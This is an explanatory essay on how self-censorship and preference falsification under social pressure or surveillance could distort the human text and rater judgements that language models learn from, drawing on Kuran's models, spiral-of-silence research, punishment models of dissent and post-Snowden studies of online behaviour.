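# Self-censorship and the Record of Human Values That AI Learns From

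## What is a hidden preference, and how could it mislead an AI system?

A hidden preference is a wish or opinion that a person keeps from others. People hide their views from employers, neighbours, governments and strangers online, and social scientists were studying this well before modern AI. Hidden preferences matter to AI developers because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about human values largely from what people have written and chosen. If people hid their preferences when they wrote or chose, the models learn from the preferences they showed instead.

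Suppose a teacher thinks the local mine should close because it harms the river, but most of her pupils' parents work there. When people discuss the mine on the town's online forum, she might write nothing. Or, if a parent asks where the teachers stand, she might reply that the mine keeps the town alive and she hopes it stays open. A company that builds language models later copies the forum into its training text, where the teacher is either missing or recorded as supporting the mine. When someone asks the finished model how people in mining towns feel about their mines, her real opinion has no influence on the answer.

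One teacher who hides a view makes almost no difference to a model. But when many people hide the same view for the same reason, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

### Private and public preferences

Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran. In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled people who must say openly which policy they favour, and who misstate their preference when they gain more than they lose by doing so. He called this preference falsification and developed the idea in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definitions. A public preference is the one a person conveys to others, while a private preference is the one they would express without social pressure. People falsify a preference when they choose to convey one that differs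 from their private preference.

The teacher's private preference is for closing the mine. Her public preference, if she posts the reply, is for keeping it open.

Not every lie or tactical choice involves a hidden preference. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient is concealing a fact rather than a preference. A voter who picks a second choice in the polling booth because the favourite cannot win is not yielding to social pressure, since nobody is watching. Someone with no settled view has no preference to hide, even if she gives a pollster an answer.

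Kuran also distinguishes public opinion, the distribution of public preferences across a society, from private opinion, the distribution of private preferences. Journalists usually use one name for both. The two can conflict, and the 1987 model implies that a policy with few private supporters may still win strong public support.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on why revolutions take everyone by surprise, wrote the public side down as a formula. Positions run from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). Each citizen *i* declares a public preference *yᵢ* and has a weight *wᵢ* for influence, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. The weights sum to 1, and "collective sentiment" is the weighted average:

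Y = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Kuran's measure of public opinion, Y, does not include citizens' private preferences, *xᵢ*. A government can therefore look secure, with Y close to 0, when most citizens' private preferences are close to 1.

Training text has a similar structure, although Kuran was not writing about it. A person's weight in that text is roughly how much she writes multiplied by how often others copy it.

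### Silence and misstatement

In these terms, silence and misstatement damage the record differently. A person who says nothing has a weight of zero, while a person who says the opposite of what she thinks keeps her weight but changes her *y*. Kuran's 1989 model contains only misstatement because every citizen in it ends up siding openly with the government or the opposition, whereas people on the internet can say nothing.

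Suppose a town has 100 adults. Sixty want the mine open, 40 want it closed, and everyone who posts does so once.

| What the 40 opponents do | Posts for the mine | Posts against | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All post sincerely | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 stay silent | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 20 post in favour | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The last two percentages are close, but an analyst could learn much more from the silent case. With 80 posts from a town of 100, anyone with a census can see that 20 people are missing. If the other 80 were sincere, true support must lie between 60% and 80%, and a confidential survey of the missing 20 could narrow that range. In the case of misstatement, no posts are missing and the 20 insincere ones look like the rest, so the analyst can't set any limits on true support without first assuming something about how many people are lying.

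Silence distorts the balance of opinion only when a larger share of one side stays quiet. If half of each camp stays quiet, the forum still shows 60% support, with 30 posts in favor and 20 against.

Besides skewing the proportions, the teacher's silence keeps what she knows about the river off the forum. If she posts in favour instead, she may add reasons she does not believe to make the post convincing. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, and a model trained on the forum learns from the false reasons as well as the false vote.

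The teacher could also take a middle course and write that she has "a few questions" about the water. Self-censorship is the broad term for holding back a view, whether by staying silent or by stating a milder or different one.

The term "chilling effect" describes self-censorship by its cause. It comes from law, and it means that people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear consequences. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) describes it as a tendency "to self-censor or constrain behaviour in the face of perceived threats". The definition includes inquiry because people can also be afraid to look things up. A teacher who decides out of fear not to search for the river's pollution figures is experiencing a chilling effect, even though she never planned to post anything.

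The legal scholar Jonathon Penney argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2021) that people who are unsure whether anyone is watching follow the social norm of the setting. They sometimes say nothing, but more often they say what the norm favours. If this is right, surveillance produces more conforming posts than gaps in the record, and the conforming posts are harder to detect.

### How a language model learns from people

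A language model learns in stages, and human opinion can enter at more than one of them.

The longest stage is usually pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of mostly public writing, called the pretraining text, and have the model predict each next token in it. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It continued with George W. Bush, followed by other office-holders and scraps of web pages.

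This procedure doesn't check whether a writer was sincere. A base model that fit the town forum perfectly would produce pro-mine posts 75% of the time after the silence and 80% of the time after the misstatement.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, they first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect preference data by asking people, called raters, to compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the best one. They use this data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

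The reward model gives each answer *A* a score *r(A)*. The usual way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even split. A one-point lead for answer A means that raters choose it about 73% of the time. Suppose raters are privately split evenly between an answer that criticises a mine and one that praises it. Some of them think their employer reads their choices, so the praise wins 73% of the comparisons. The reward model will fit a gap of one point, although the gap would be zero if everyone had chosen sincerely.

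The last step can enlarge that error because it is designed to raise the score, not to match the proportions in which raters chose each answer. Developers restrain it with a penalty, usually written β, for drifting away from the starting model. In the textbook version of the problem, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the praising answer by e^(gap/β). With a gap of one and a β of 0.2, even odds become about 148 to 1. Real training never reaches the ideal solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction, which is one reason developers are wary of optimizing too hard against a reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

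Some training does not use human preferences. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for answers that an automatic check finds correct. AI systems also judge some answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a written statement of principles to generate training examples and rankings of answers. A human rater's caution cannot directly affect such a ranking.

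In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. For ethics, they want the model to draw on how people actually use and argue about words like "goodness". That is a reasonable place to start, but a model can learn only from the part of human practice that people were willing to put on record, so human writing can still mislead it about the preferences they kept hidden.

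### Value learning and pluralistic alignment

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they say, choose or do. It includes training a reward model on raters' choices and observing what people buy, click or avoid. *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 1990) gives a reason to doubt that the second method is safer, even though actions take more commitment than words. A person who joins a riot against the government shows only that he would rather riot than not. This does not show that he wants a new government, because he may have joined only out of fear of what would happen to those who did not take part.

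Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ, rather than a single average person. A developer might do this by having the model present several views, by letting users steer it, or by matching its answers to the spread of opinion in a population. Each approach requires knowing which views exist and, for some purposes, how many people hold them. A group will look smaller than it is if its members keep quiet, and will look like part of the majority if they pretend to agree with it.

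### The argument in five links

The claim that self-censorship misleads AI, and that something can be done about it, depends on five premises, any of which could be false.

1. AI raises the cost of speaking. Software can now search years of someone's posts, recognise a face in a crowd or fabricate a recording, and Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, names AI beside big data and online mobs as a threat to people's freedoms. The link breaks if people do not notice the new risks, or if older ones, such as a disapproving boss, had already silenced everyone who was going to be silenced.

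2. People hold back as a result. They might speak anyway, or complain about the risk and change nothing. Lawyers, judges and researchers have long been sceptical of chilling effects, as Penney acknowledges in the book's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2025).

3. The record shifts. Enough people have to hide the same view, in the places from which developers collect text and ratings, to change the overall balance. If both sides go equally quiet, or if the quiet side writes freely under false names, the balance may hardly move.

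4. Models absorb the shift. A model also learns from anonymous surveys, election results, novels and history books, any of which might outweigh a skewed forum. Later training might overwrite what the model took from pretraining text. Lambert sets out a view on which post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains, which would let a skew survive, but expects that view to hold only where post-training is light.

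5. Developers can correct the shift. For that they need a way to estimate what people hide, preferably without exposing anyone. If sincere and insincere statements leave identical traces, no amount of extra data of the same kind will separate them.

The first four links describe the problem, and the fifth concerns the remedy. Someone who gives each of the first four an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. The rest of the argument depends least on the link from AI to the risks of speaking openly. People hid their views long before anyone could search a million posts in a second, so the text that models learn from could be skewed even if AI has added nothing to the pressure. But without that link, the argument would no longer give a reason to expect the skew to grow.

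A model that absorbs a shift can misreport what people think, as in the question about mining towns, or adopt the skewed view as its own standard for a good answer. A user can check a misreport against a decent survey, but a skewed standard is harder to catch because it shows up only as a slight bias in advice on other subjects.

The following sections test these links, starting with the conditions that lead people to hide a view. A later section covers whether an AI system should act on preferences that people have chosen to keep to themselves, a question the chain leaves out.

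## When does a person decide to hide a view?

In Kuran's account, a person about to take a public position weighs the outcome she wants, the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, and how other people will treat her. Rasmusen's *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone would like a policy set at 30 and would feel most honest saying 30, but others would respond best if she said 70. She will say 30 if she cares little for her reputation, or 70 if she cares little for self-expression and doubts that her statement can affect the result. More likely, all three considerations carry some weight and she says something in between.

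In a large population the outcome drops out of the choice. Kuran omits it from his 1989 model because one citizen's declaration has almost no effect on what a country does, so each citizen takes the outcome as given. Two terms remain:

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

As before, *x* is her private preference and *y* her public one. *R* is the value of her reputation, which rises with the number of people already on the side she joins, because supporters give each other company and a sense of importance. *N* is the value of her integrity, which falls as *y* moves away from *x*.

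Let 0 stand for keeping the town's mine open and 1 for closing it, and suppose that reputation and integrity count equally and both rise linearly. A person does best to join the opponents once her private view, *x*, plus the share of the town she expects to oppose the mine openly is more than 1. The teacher, with an *x* of 0.8, will publicly back the mine until she expects more than 20% of the town to oppose it openly. For a colleague with an *x* of 0.6, the threshold is 40%. With these weights, nobody will be the first to oppose the mine, since even a person with an *x* of 1 must expect some others to oppose it. But someone who gives integrity twice the weight of reputation will oppose it alone if her *x* is above 0.75.

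Rasmusen objects that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may decide the outcome, so they might exaggerate a view, or hide how extreme it is, to influence that outcome. A committee's minutes can therefore misrepresent its members' views even when nobody is afraid.

### How one person's silence affects the next

Suppose five teachers at the school all want the mine closed, but each will say so at a staff meeting only once enough colleagues have. The first needs nobody else to have spoken, the second needs one colleague, the third two, the fourth three and the fifth four. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and so on until all five have spoken.

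Now suppose the mine has just hired the second teacher's brother, so she waits for two people to speak before her instead of one. The first teacher speaks and nobody follows, because the second and third are each waiting for one more person and the other two are waiting for even more. The second teacher's caution has kept three others silent too, so the minutes show one opponent instead of five, although no one's opinion of the mine has changed.

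*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) models a cascade among ten agents. If their thresholds are evenly spaced, the cascade reaches all ten, but a gap in the middle stops it permanently at five. The paper credits the sociologist Mark Granovetter with showing that the result depends on how thresholds are spread as well as on their average. The model also lets some peers exert more pressure than others, so a well-liked head teacher might count as two peers.

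Kuran's model has the same property for a whole society. In one of his examples, if people expect the opposition's share to be below 50%, public support for it falls to zero. If they expect more than 50%, it rises to 80%. Both results are self-sustaining and compatible with the same private preferences. In another example, a fifth of the population comes to hold the most anti-government preference possible, and still nobody expresses it in public.

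An archive from just before a cascade could therefore look very different from one from just after it, even if private opinion had hardly changed. Kuran's main case is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. The surprise alone does not prove the theory, because private opinion may also have changed quickly in those months, and nobody measured Iranians' thresholds beforehand.

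### What people think others think

Noelle-Neumann, who directed a German polling institute, proposed in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people fear isolation and so constantly estimate which opinions around them are gaining ground. Those who think their side is winning talk freely, while those who think it is losing say less. Their silence makes their side look weaker, which silences more of them.

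To test this, she asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. The August 1972 sample included 229 people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country and welcomed it, and 388 who expected it and saw it as a danger. About 121 people in the first group (53%) would have liked to discuss it, compared with about 109 in the second (28%). The people who welcomed socialism were 37% of the two groups combined but 53% of those willing to talk.

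The gap appeared among people interested in politics (67% against 43%) and among those who were not (34% against 16%), so interest alone does not explain it. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoy arguing with strangers, and people may not act on a real train journey as they say they would on an imagined one. The results on two topics also contradicted the prediction. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were clear minorities but were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a "hard core" who no longer care about isolation.

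Later research supports a weak version of the theory. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and how willing they were to express it. That correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak. The relationship was no weaker online than offline. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives, which is roughly the position of the teacher in a mining town.

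*Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) used 390 survey responses and 20 interviews to examine what social media users do instead of speaking openly. People who had larger audiences, posted less often and felt less support were less likely to share their opinions. Those who did share their opinions often shifted them towards what they took to be the group's norm. These are associations in self-reported data, and someone who expects hostility may choose to post less, so the survey cannot establish which comes first.

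People can also misjudge what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most of the others accept it. At the stalled staff meeting, each of the four silent teachers might take the others' silence as support for the mine.

A cascade can stall even without pluralistic ignorance. The second teacher may know that all her colleagues agree with her and still want two of them to take the risk first. A confidential staff survey would correct mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think, but she would speak only if it also made her expect others to. Kuran allows that exposing how many people are pretending could set off a cascade, provided that private preferences and incentives already make one possible.

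Some people who go along with a group are not hiding anything. Rasmusen points out that a person may copy others because she trusts their judgement more than her own, as when a party of diners lets one person choose the dishes. Noelle-Neumann's "fear of isolation" also covers doubt about one's own judgement, so her theory does not separate people who conceal a view from people who have lost confidence in it. Over time, pressure may also prevent a view from forming at all. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models a society in which lasting stigma reduces people's capacity to reach an independent view, until "there is little left to falsify". A perfectly confidential survey would find no hidden opposition there. It would correctly record what people currently prefer but could not show what they would have preferred with more freedom to think.

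### Four conditions for a dishonest answer

The theories so far deal with whole groups. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, ask when one person will misreport in a survey. Sensitivity bias is the share of people who report a view or act minus the share who truly hold or did it, where the sensitivity of the question causes the difference. If 40% of voters sold their votes and a quarter of those deny it, a survey finds 30% and the bias is minus 10 percentage points. The theory requires four conditions:

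1. The respondent has an audience in mind. It could be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room, the government, or the respondent herself, if there is something she does not want to admit.
2. She believes this audience can learn her answer, at least approximately.
3. She believes she knows which answer it would prefer, or that it would prefer her not to answer.
4. She expects a cost, to herself or to others, if she does not comply. The cost could be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence.

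All four concern what the respondent believes. People may give false answers to a completely confidential survey if they doubt the promise of confidentiality, and they may answer honestly under surveillance they don't know about.

A researcher has to check the conditions separately for each audience. Vote buying is illegal in most places, so a voter may fear the authorities. In the Philippines the state rarely enforces the law, and Blair and colleagues cite this as one suggested reason voters there seem fairly open about selling their votes. But a voter who doesn't fear prosecution may still not want an interviewer to think she was poor enough to sell her vote.

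Blair and colleagues developed the conditions for surveys, but the conditions also apply to the town forum. The teacher is thinking of the parents, knows they can read her posts, knows what most of them want to hear, and expects complaints if she says something else. A secret ballot removes the second condition, and so does an anonymous account if she trusts it to stay anonymous.

According to the theory, bias occurs "if and only if" all four conditions are present. The conditions seem insufficient, because they establish only that a person is under pressure, and she can still tell the truth despite the consequences she expects. They also don't explain why Blair and colleagues' own survey estimates, which a later section covers, usually show biases under 10 percentage points.

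### How punishment changes what people say

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model the decision to give in. A single authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, faces many individuals. The model has five main quantities:

- Desired dissent (δ), from 0 to 1, is how much a person would like to oppose the authority.
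- Boldness (β) is how much she values acting on that desire compared with avoiding punishment.
- Tolerance (τ) is the highest level of dissent the authority permits.
- Surveillance (ν) is the chance that the authority notices even the mildest act.
- Severity (ψ) sets how harsh the punishment is.

Each person chooses a level of expressed dissent, *a*, no higher than her desired level. The authority notices it with probability ν + (1 − ν)*a*, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. The authority punishes only dissent that it notices and that exceeds its tolerance. Each unit of dissent she holds back lowers her utility by β.

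Under uniform punishment, every offence carries the same penalty, ψ. An example would be a government that bars any reporter it considers hostile. A person whose desired dissent is above the tolerance then has two sensible options: to speak fully, or to retreat to the tolerance level, where she is safe. If β is larger than (1 − ν)ψ, she speaks when her desired dissent is greater than

(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

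Otherwise she always retreats.

With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, the formula gives 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6. A person at 0.8 who retreats to 0.2 gives up 0.6 of dissent and so loses 1.2. Speaking carries a 90% chance of a penalty of 1, an expected loss of 0.9, so she speaks. A person at 0.5 would lose 0.6 by retreating and an expected 0.75 by speaking, so he retreats to 0.2.

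Raising the severity to 1.5 moves the threshold to 0.92. The person at 0.8 now expects a penalty of 1.35 for speaking and retreats too. At a severity of 1.6 or higher, nobody with this boldness speaks above the permitted level.

A more tolerant authority can also lead a strong dissenter to say less. If the severity stays at 1 and the tolerance rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the person at 0.8 loses only 0.8 by retreating, which is less than the 0.9 she expects to lose by speaking. She lowers her expressed dissent to 0.4, while the person at 0.5 moves up from 0.2 to 0.4, so the two now sound identical.

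Under proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ multiplied by the distance above the tolerance. A speeding fine works like this, as do many platforms' rules, under which a user may lose a post, then advertising income, then the account. Stronger dissent now raises both the chance of punishment and its size, so the expected penalty grows faster than the dissent does. With surveillance below 1, each person has a cap on what is worth saying:

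½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

With the same values and a severity of 2, the cap is 0.6. The person at 0.5 speaks fully, because her expected punishment is 0.45 and she would lose 0.6 by retreating. The person at 0.8 softens to 0.6, which gives her a total expected loss of 1.04, compared with 1.08 for full dissent and 1.20 for retreating to 0.2.

Applied to five people of equal boldness, the two rules leave these levels of expressed dissent:

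| Desired dissent | Uniform, severity 1 | Uniform, severity 1.5 | Proportional, severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average: 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

(The severities of the two rules are not comparable, since one is a fixed penalty and the other a rate.)

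Daymude and colleagues do not discuss training data, but their model implies that the form of punishment determines which opinions are missing from it. Nobody has tested this inference on real text. Uniform punishment removes the middle of the range of opinion. With a severity of 1, the record contains only near-loyalists and strong opponents, and a reader could easily conclude that the town is polarised. Proportional punishment keeps the middle and removes the extremes, so the same town looks moderate. The averages, 0.45 and 0.42, are nearly the same, so an analyst who checked only those would miss the difference.

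Real people differ in boldness, so the middle would thin out instead of disappearing. For example, a person at 0.5 with a boldness of 3 would speak under the first rule. But everyone who retreats under uniform punishment retreats to the same place, whatever their boldness. A cluster of statements just inside the permitted limit might therefore be a sign of hidden dissent, if an analyst could distinguish it from sincere mild criticism. Proportional punishment can also produce a cluster there. With the values used above, anyone with a boldness of 1.2 or less who wants to go past the limit retreats exactly to it, while bolder people stop at caps that rise with their boldness.

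Perfect surveillance changes the outcome when punishment is proportional. If the authority sees everything, anyone whose boldness at least matches the severity of punishment speaks fully, and everyone else goes no further than the authority tolerates. The record then omits the full views of timid people whose opinions exceed that limit, whether slightly or by a lot.

People may be censoring themselves even when few are visibly punished. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, an authority can silence any population without punishing anyone if it tolerates no dissent, has total surveillance and threatens a severe enough punishment. They also simulated an authority that could only make small random changes to its tolerance, surveillance and severity, and kept those that lowered the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, it first allowed all dissent because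 punishing almost everyone was too burdensome. It then tightened gradually, and people gave up a little dissent at a time. By round 5,000, both dissent and punishment had nearly vanished. The authority almost never managed to suppress populations that were bold enough and had a moderate desire to dissent.

The evidence for the model is mostly illustrative. The paper compares it with real events, including the fall in visits to sensitive Wikipedia articles after the 2013 surveillance revelations, but does not estimate anyone's boldness or desired dissent from data. People in the model can misjudge the authority's settings and act on those mistaken estimates, much as Blair and colleagues' respondents act on their beliefs.

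The model's largest simplification is that people respond to one authority and not to each other. The teacher has to consider parents, a head teacher and perhaps a future employer, who may want different things and punish in different ways. The main model also cannot produce the cascade at the staff meeting, because one person speaking does not make it safer for the next. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues let people's desired dissent or boldness drift towards the average of their neighbours'. Strong, bold dissenters were rare, so the averaging usually pulled them towards the cautious majority. A small group of them did not set off a wider revolt.

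## How much does being watched reduce what people say?

The theories explain why a watched person might hold back, but measuring how much people do so is hard, because surveillance rarely starts on a known date. Public awareness of existing surveillance, however, grew in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The public learned of PRISM, one of the government's online surveillance programmes, and researchers could look for a sudden change in what people did online.

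### Reading and searching after Snowden

Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

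A comparison of averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a slow decline that was already under way. Penney therefore fitted two straight lines, one on each side of June 2013:

views = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × (months since June 2013)

Here *b* is the original monthly trend, *c* is the sudden change in views and *d* is the change in trend. The estimate for *c* was a drop of 995,085 views, more than 30% of the total for May 2013.

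The article on Hamas had a large influence on that figure. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without this article, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and a monthly gain of 41,421 views turned into a monthly loss of 26,092. There is still evidence of a sudden drop when the article is included, but the trend no longer changes significantly, so the evidence for a lasting decline depends on leaving it out.

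Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that general traffic does not explain. Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters found most sensitive with articles that should not worry anyone. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the analysis, although that fall was not statistically significant, and by 7% after a correction for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by 2%. Depending on the comparison, the extra fall for terrorism articles could be from 7 to 24 percentage points.

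The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the article view counts cover only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That move could explain part of the later decline, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in a single month, and it should have affected the infrastructure articles too.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) measured Google searches in 11 countries for 282 terms that raters had scored for sensitivity. A 2017 version covered 41 countries. It found significant falls in searches both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive ones, according to the literature review *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). Penney puts the fall at 5%, and the Brennan Center, a US law and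 policy institute, gives the same figure for American searches for government-sensitive terms.

Press coverage overstated the early results. The statistics blog post *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (StatsChat, 2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The change was small, and in the version of the study then available, it appeared only in the United States.

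Penney has several criticisms of the search study. Its data source, Google Trends, reports each term as a share of all searches in a region and rescales the result from 0 to 100, so a 5% fall cannot be converted into a number of missing searches. The study also had no true control group, because the news could reach everyone. And some people may have switched to another search engine and typed the same words there, rather than giving up the search. Rosso and colleagues (2020), whom Festic and colleagues include in their review, found a jump in traffic to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-protecting search engine, starting in June 2013, which supports this last possibility.

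How long the effect lasted is uncertain. Penney's counts were still falling after 14 months, at least with the Hamas article excluded. But he also cites a 2015 study by Sören Preibusch of searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of the anonymity browser Tor, which found that people's new habits "faded quickly".

Both main studies concern what people looked up. When a reader avoids Wikipedia's article on dirty bombs, its text stays the same, and so does the training data for a language model that learns from Wikipedia. The findings apply to training text only if people who are afraid to read about a subject are also afraid to write about it.

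### Experiments with reminders

Some other event in June 2013 might explain the results. An experimenter can avoid that problem by randomly choosing who is prompted to think about surveillance and when.

Festic and colleagues recruited 827 internet users, representative of German-speaking Switzerland by age, gender and education, and sent them 19 prompts over six weeks in autumn 2023. Each prompt was a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that brought up the automatic collection of people's data, which the researchers call dataveillance. For one prompt, the ordinary article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of what their data might reveal. Participants thought the study was about how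 they read news.

They then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. On average, the same person's rating was 0.17 points lower after a surveillance version (95% confidence interval: 0.13 to 0.21). Women's ratings were 0.36 points below men's regardless of the version. The effect of surveillance varied between people, from about −0.50 to +0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six became more comfortable after reading about surveillance.

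Nobody in the experiment posted an opinion. A person can feel uneasy and post anyway, or feel perfectly comfortable and have nothing to say.

Two other measures came closer to behaviour. Participants could search for information on the subject and paste in a link, and for some subjects they could answer a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID vaccination. The surveillance version cut the odds of searching by 13% and the odds of answering by 23%. Someone who would otherwise do each half the time would search about 47% of the time and answer about 44%.

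It is less clear that feeling watched caused these changes. The surveillance versions raised participants' agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the change in comfort. An article about women deleting their apps could also make a reader warier of the subject itself.

Festic and colleagues also compared people with each other. Those who happened to receive more surveillance versions were significantly less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing personal information. Chance gave most people a similar number of surveillance versions, around 13 out of 19, which left little variation to analyse, so the nonsignificant results don't show that the effect disappears over time. For opinions, the estimated difference between receiving no surveillance versions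 and receiving only surveillance versions was −0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.26. This is compatible with no effect and with one five times as large as the effect within individuals.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, where people have more to fear from the state than Swiss participants giving opinions about dating apps. The Kazakh authorities arrested thousands of people around the mass protests of January 2022, and the law requires people to register their SIM cards with an ID. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan took the online survey. They were randomly assigned to read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, to read that encryption kept their answers confidential, or to read only the standard instructions.

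The survey then asked whether three things were generally justified. People could answer "yes", "no" or "prefer not to answer". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares that Karpa reports.

| Question | Declined, no reminder | Declined, surveillance reminder | "Justified" among those who answered, no reminder | "Justified" among those who answered, surveillance reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
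| Taking part in protests for political change | 28.6% | 32.6% | 45% | 44% |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | 34.2% | 44% | 45% |
| Russia's war in Ukraine | 31.6% | 34.8% | 37% | 40% |

On average, the reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points. (Karpa's main regression table gives 0.003 instead of 0.033, apparently a misprint.) Most of the result came from the protest question. The effect on the sanctions question was not statistically significant, and the effect on the war question was only marginally significant. The reminder had no effect on refusals to answer a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week.

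The last two columns matter more for anyone who learns from the answers. On protests and sanctions, both sides lost answers at similar rates, so the balance of opinion moved by only about a point. On the war, nearly all the lost answers were "not justified", so apparent support rose from 37% to 40%. With roughly 1,100 answers in each group, that shift could be due to chance. But it shows how a modest increase in people withholding their views could make a population look more favourable to a war than it is.

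The reminder mostly affected people who followed foreign media, about a third of the sample. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else, although they were about 12 points less likely to refuse in general. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which questions are dangerous. Another possibility is that many of the others were already keeping quiet, so a reminder had little effect on them.

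Promising encryption changed refusals by 0.3 points, too little to detect statistically. Karpa concludes that privacy technology is no remedy for surveillance, possibly because people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. The experiment tested only a few sentences about encryption, which is too little to support that conclusion. Participants may not have believed the promise, since they had to give a phone number to get paid, in a country where phone numbers can be traced to names. Blair and colleagues' conditions for sensitivity bias depend on that belief.

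### Where researchers found little

Several studies have looked for a chill and found hardly any. The following results come from the review by Festic and colleagues.

Germany's NetzDG law was meant to reduce hate speech on social media, but critics of such laws worry that they also discourage lawful posts. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages belonging to German parties and media outlets. In the two months after the law took effect, the share of deleted comments rose slightly, but they found no further sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. The study looked at a speech law rather than surveillance, and people who comment on a party's page may be harder to intimidate than most. Still, it is the only study here that counted what people wrote in public, so its data are the closest to the text that AI developers collect.

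Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong twice, before and after the national security law came into force there. They found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but the fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and those who did so were more politically engaged. If careful people move their arguments to places that only friends can see, they are still speaking, but a developer who gathers public text would miss what they say.

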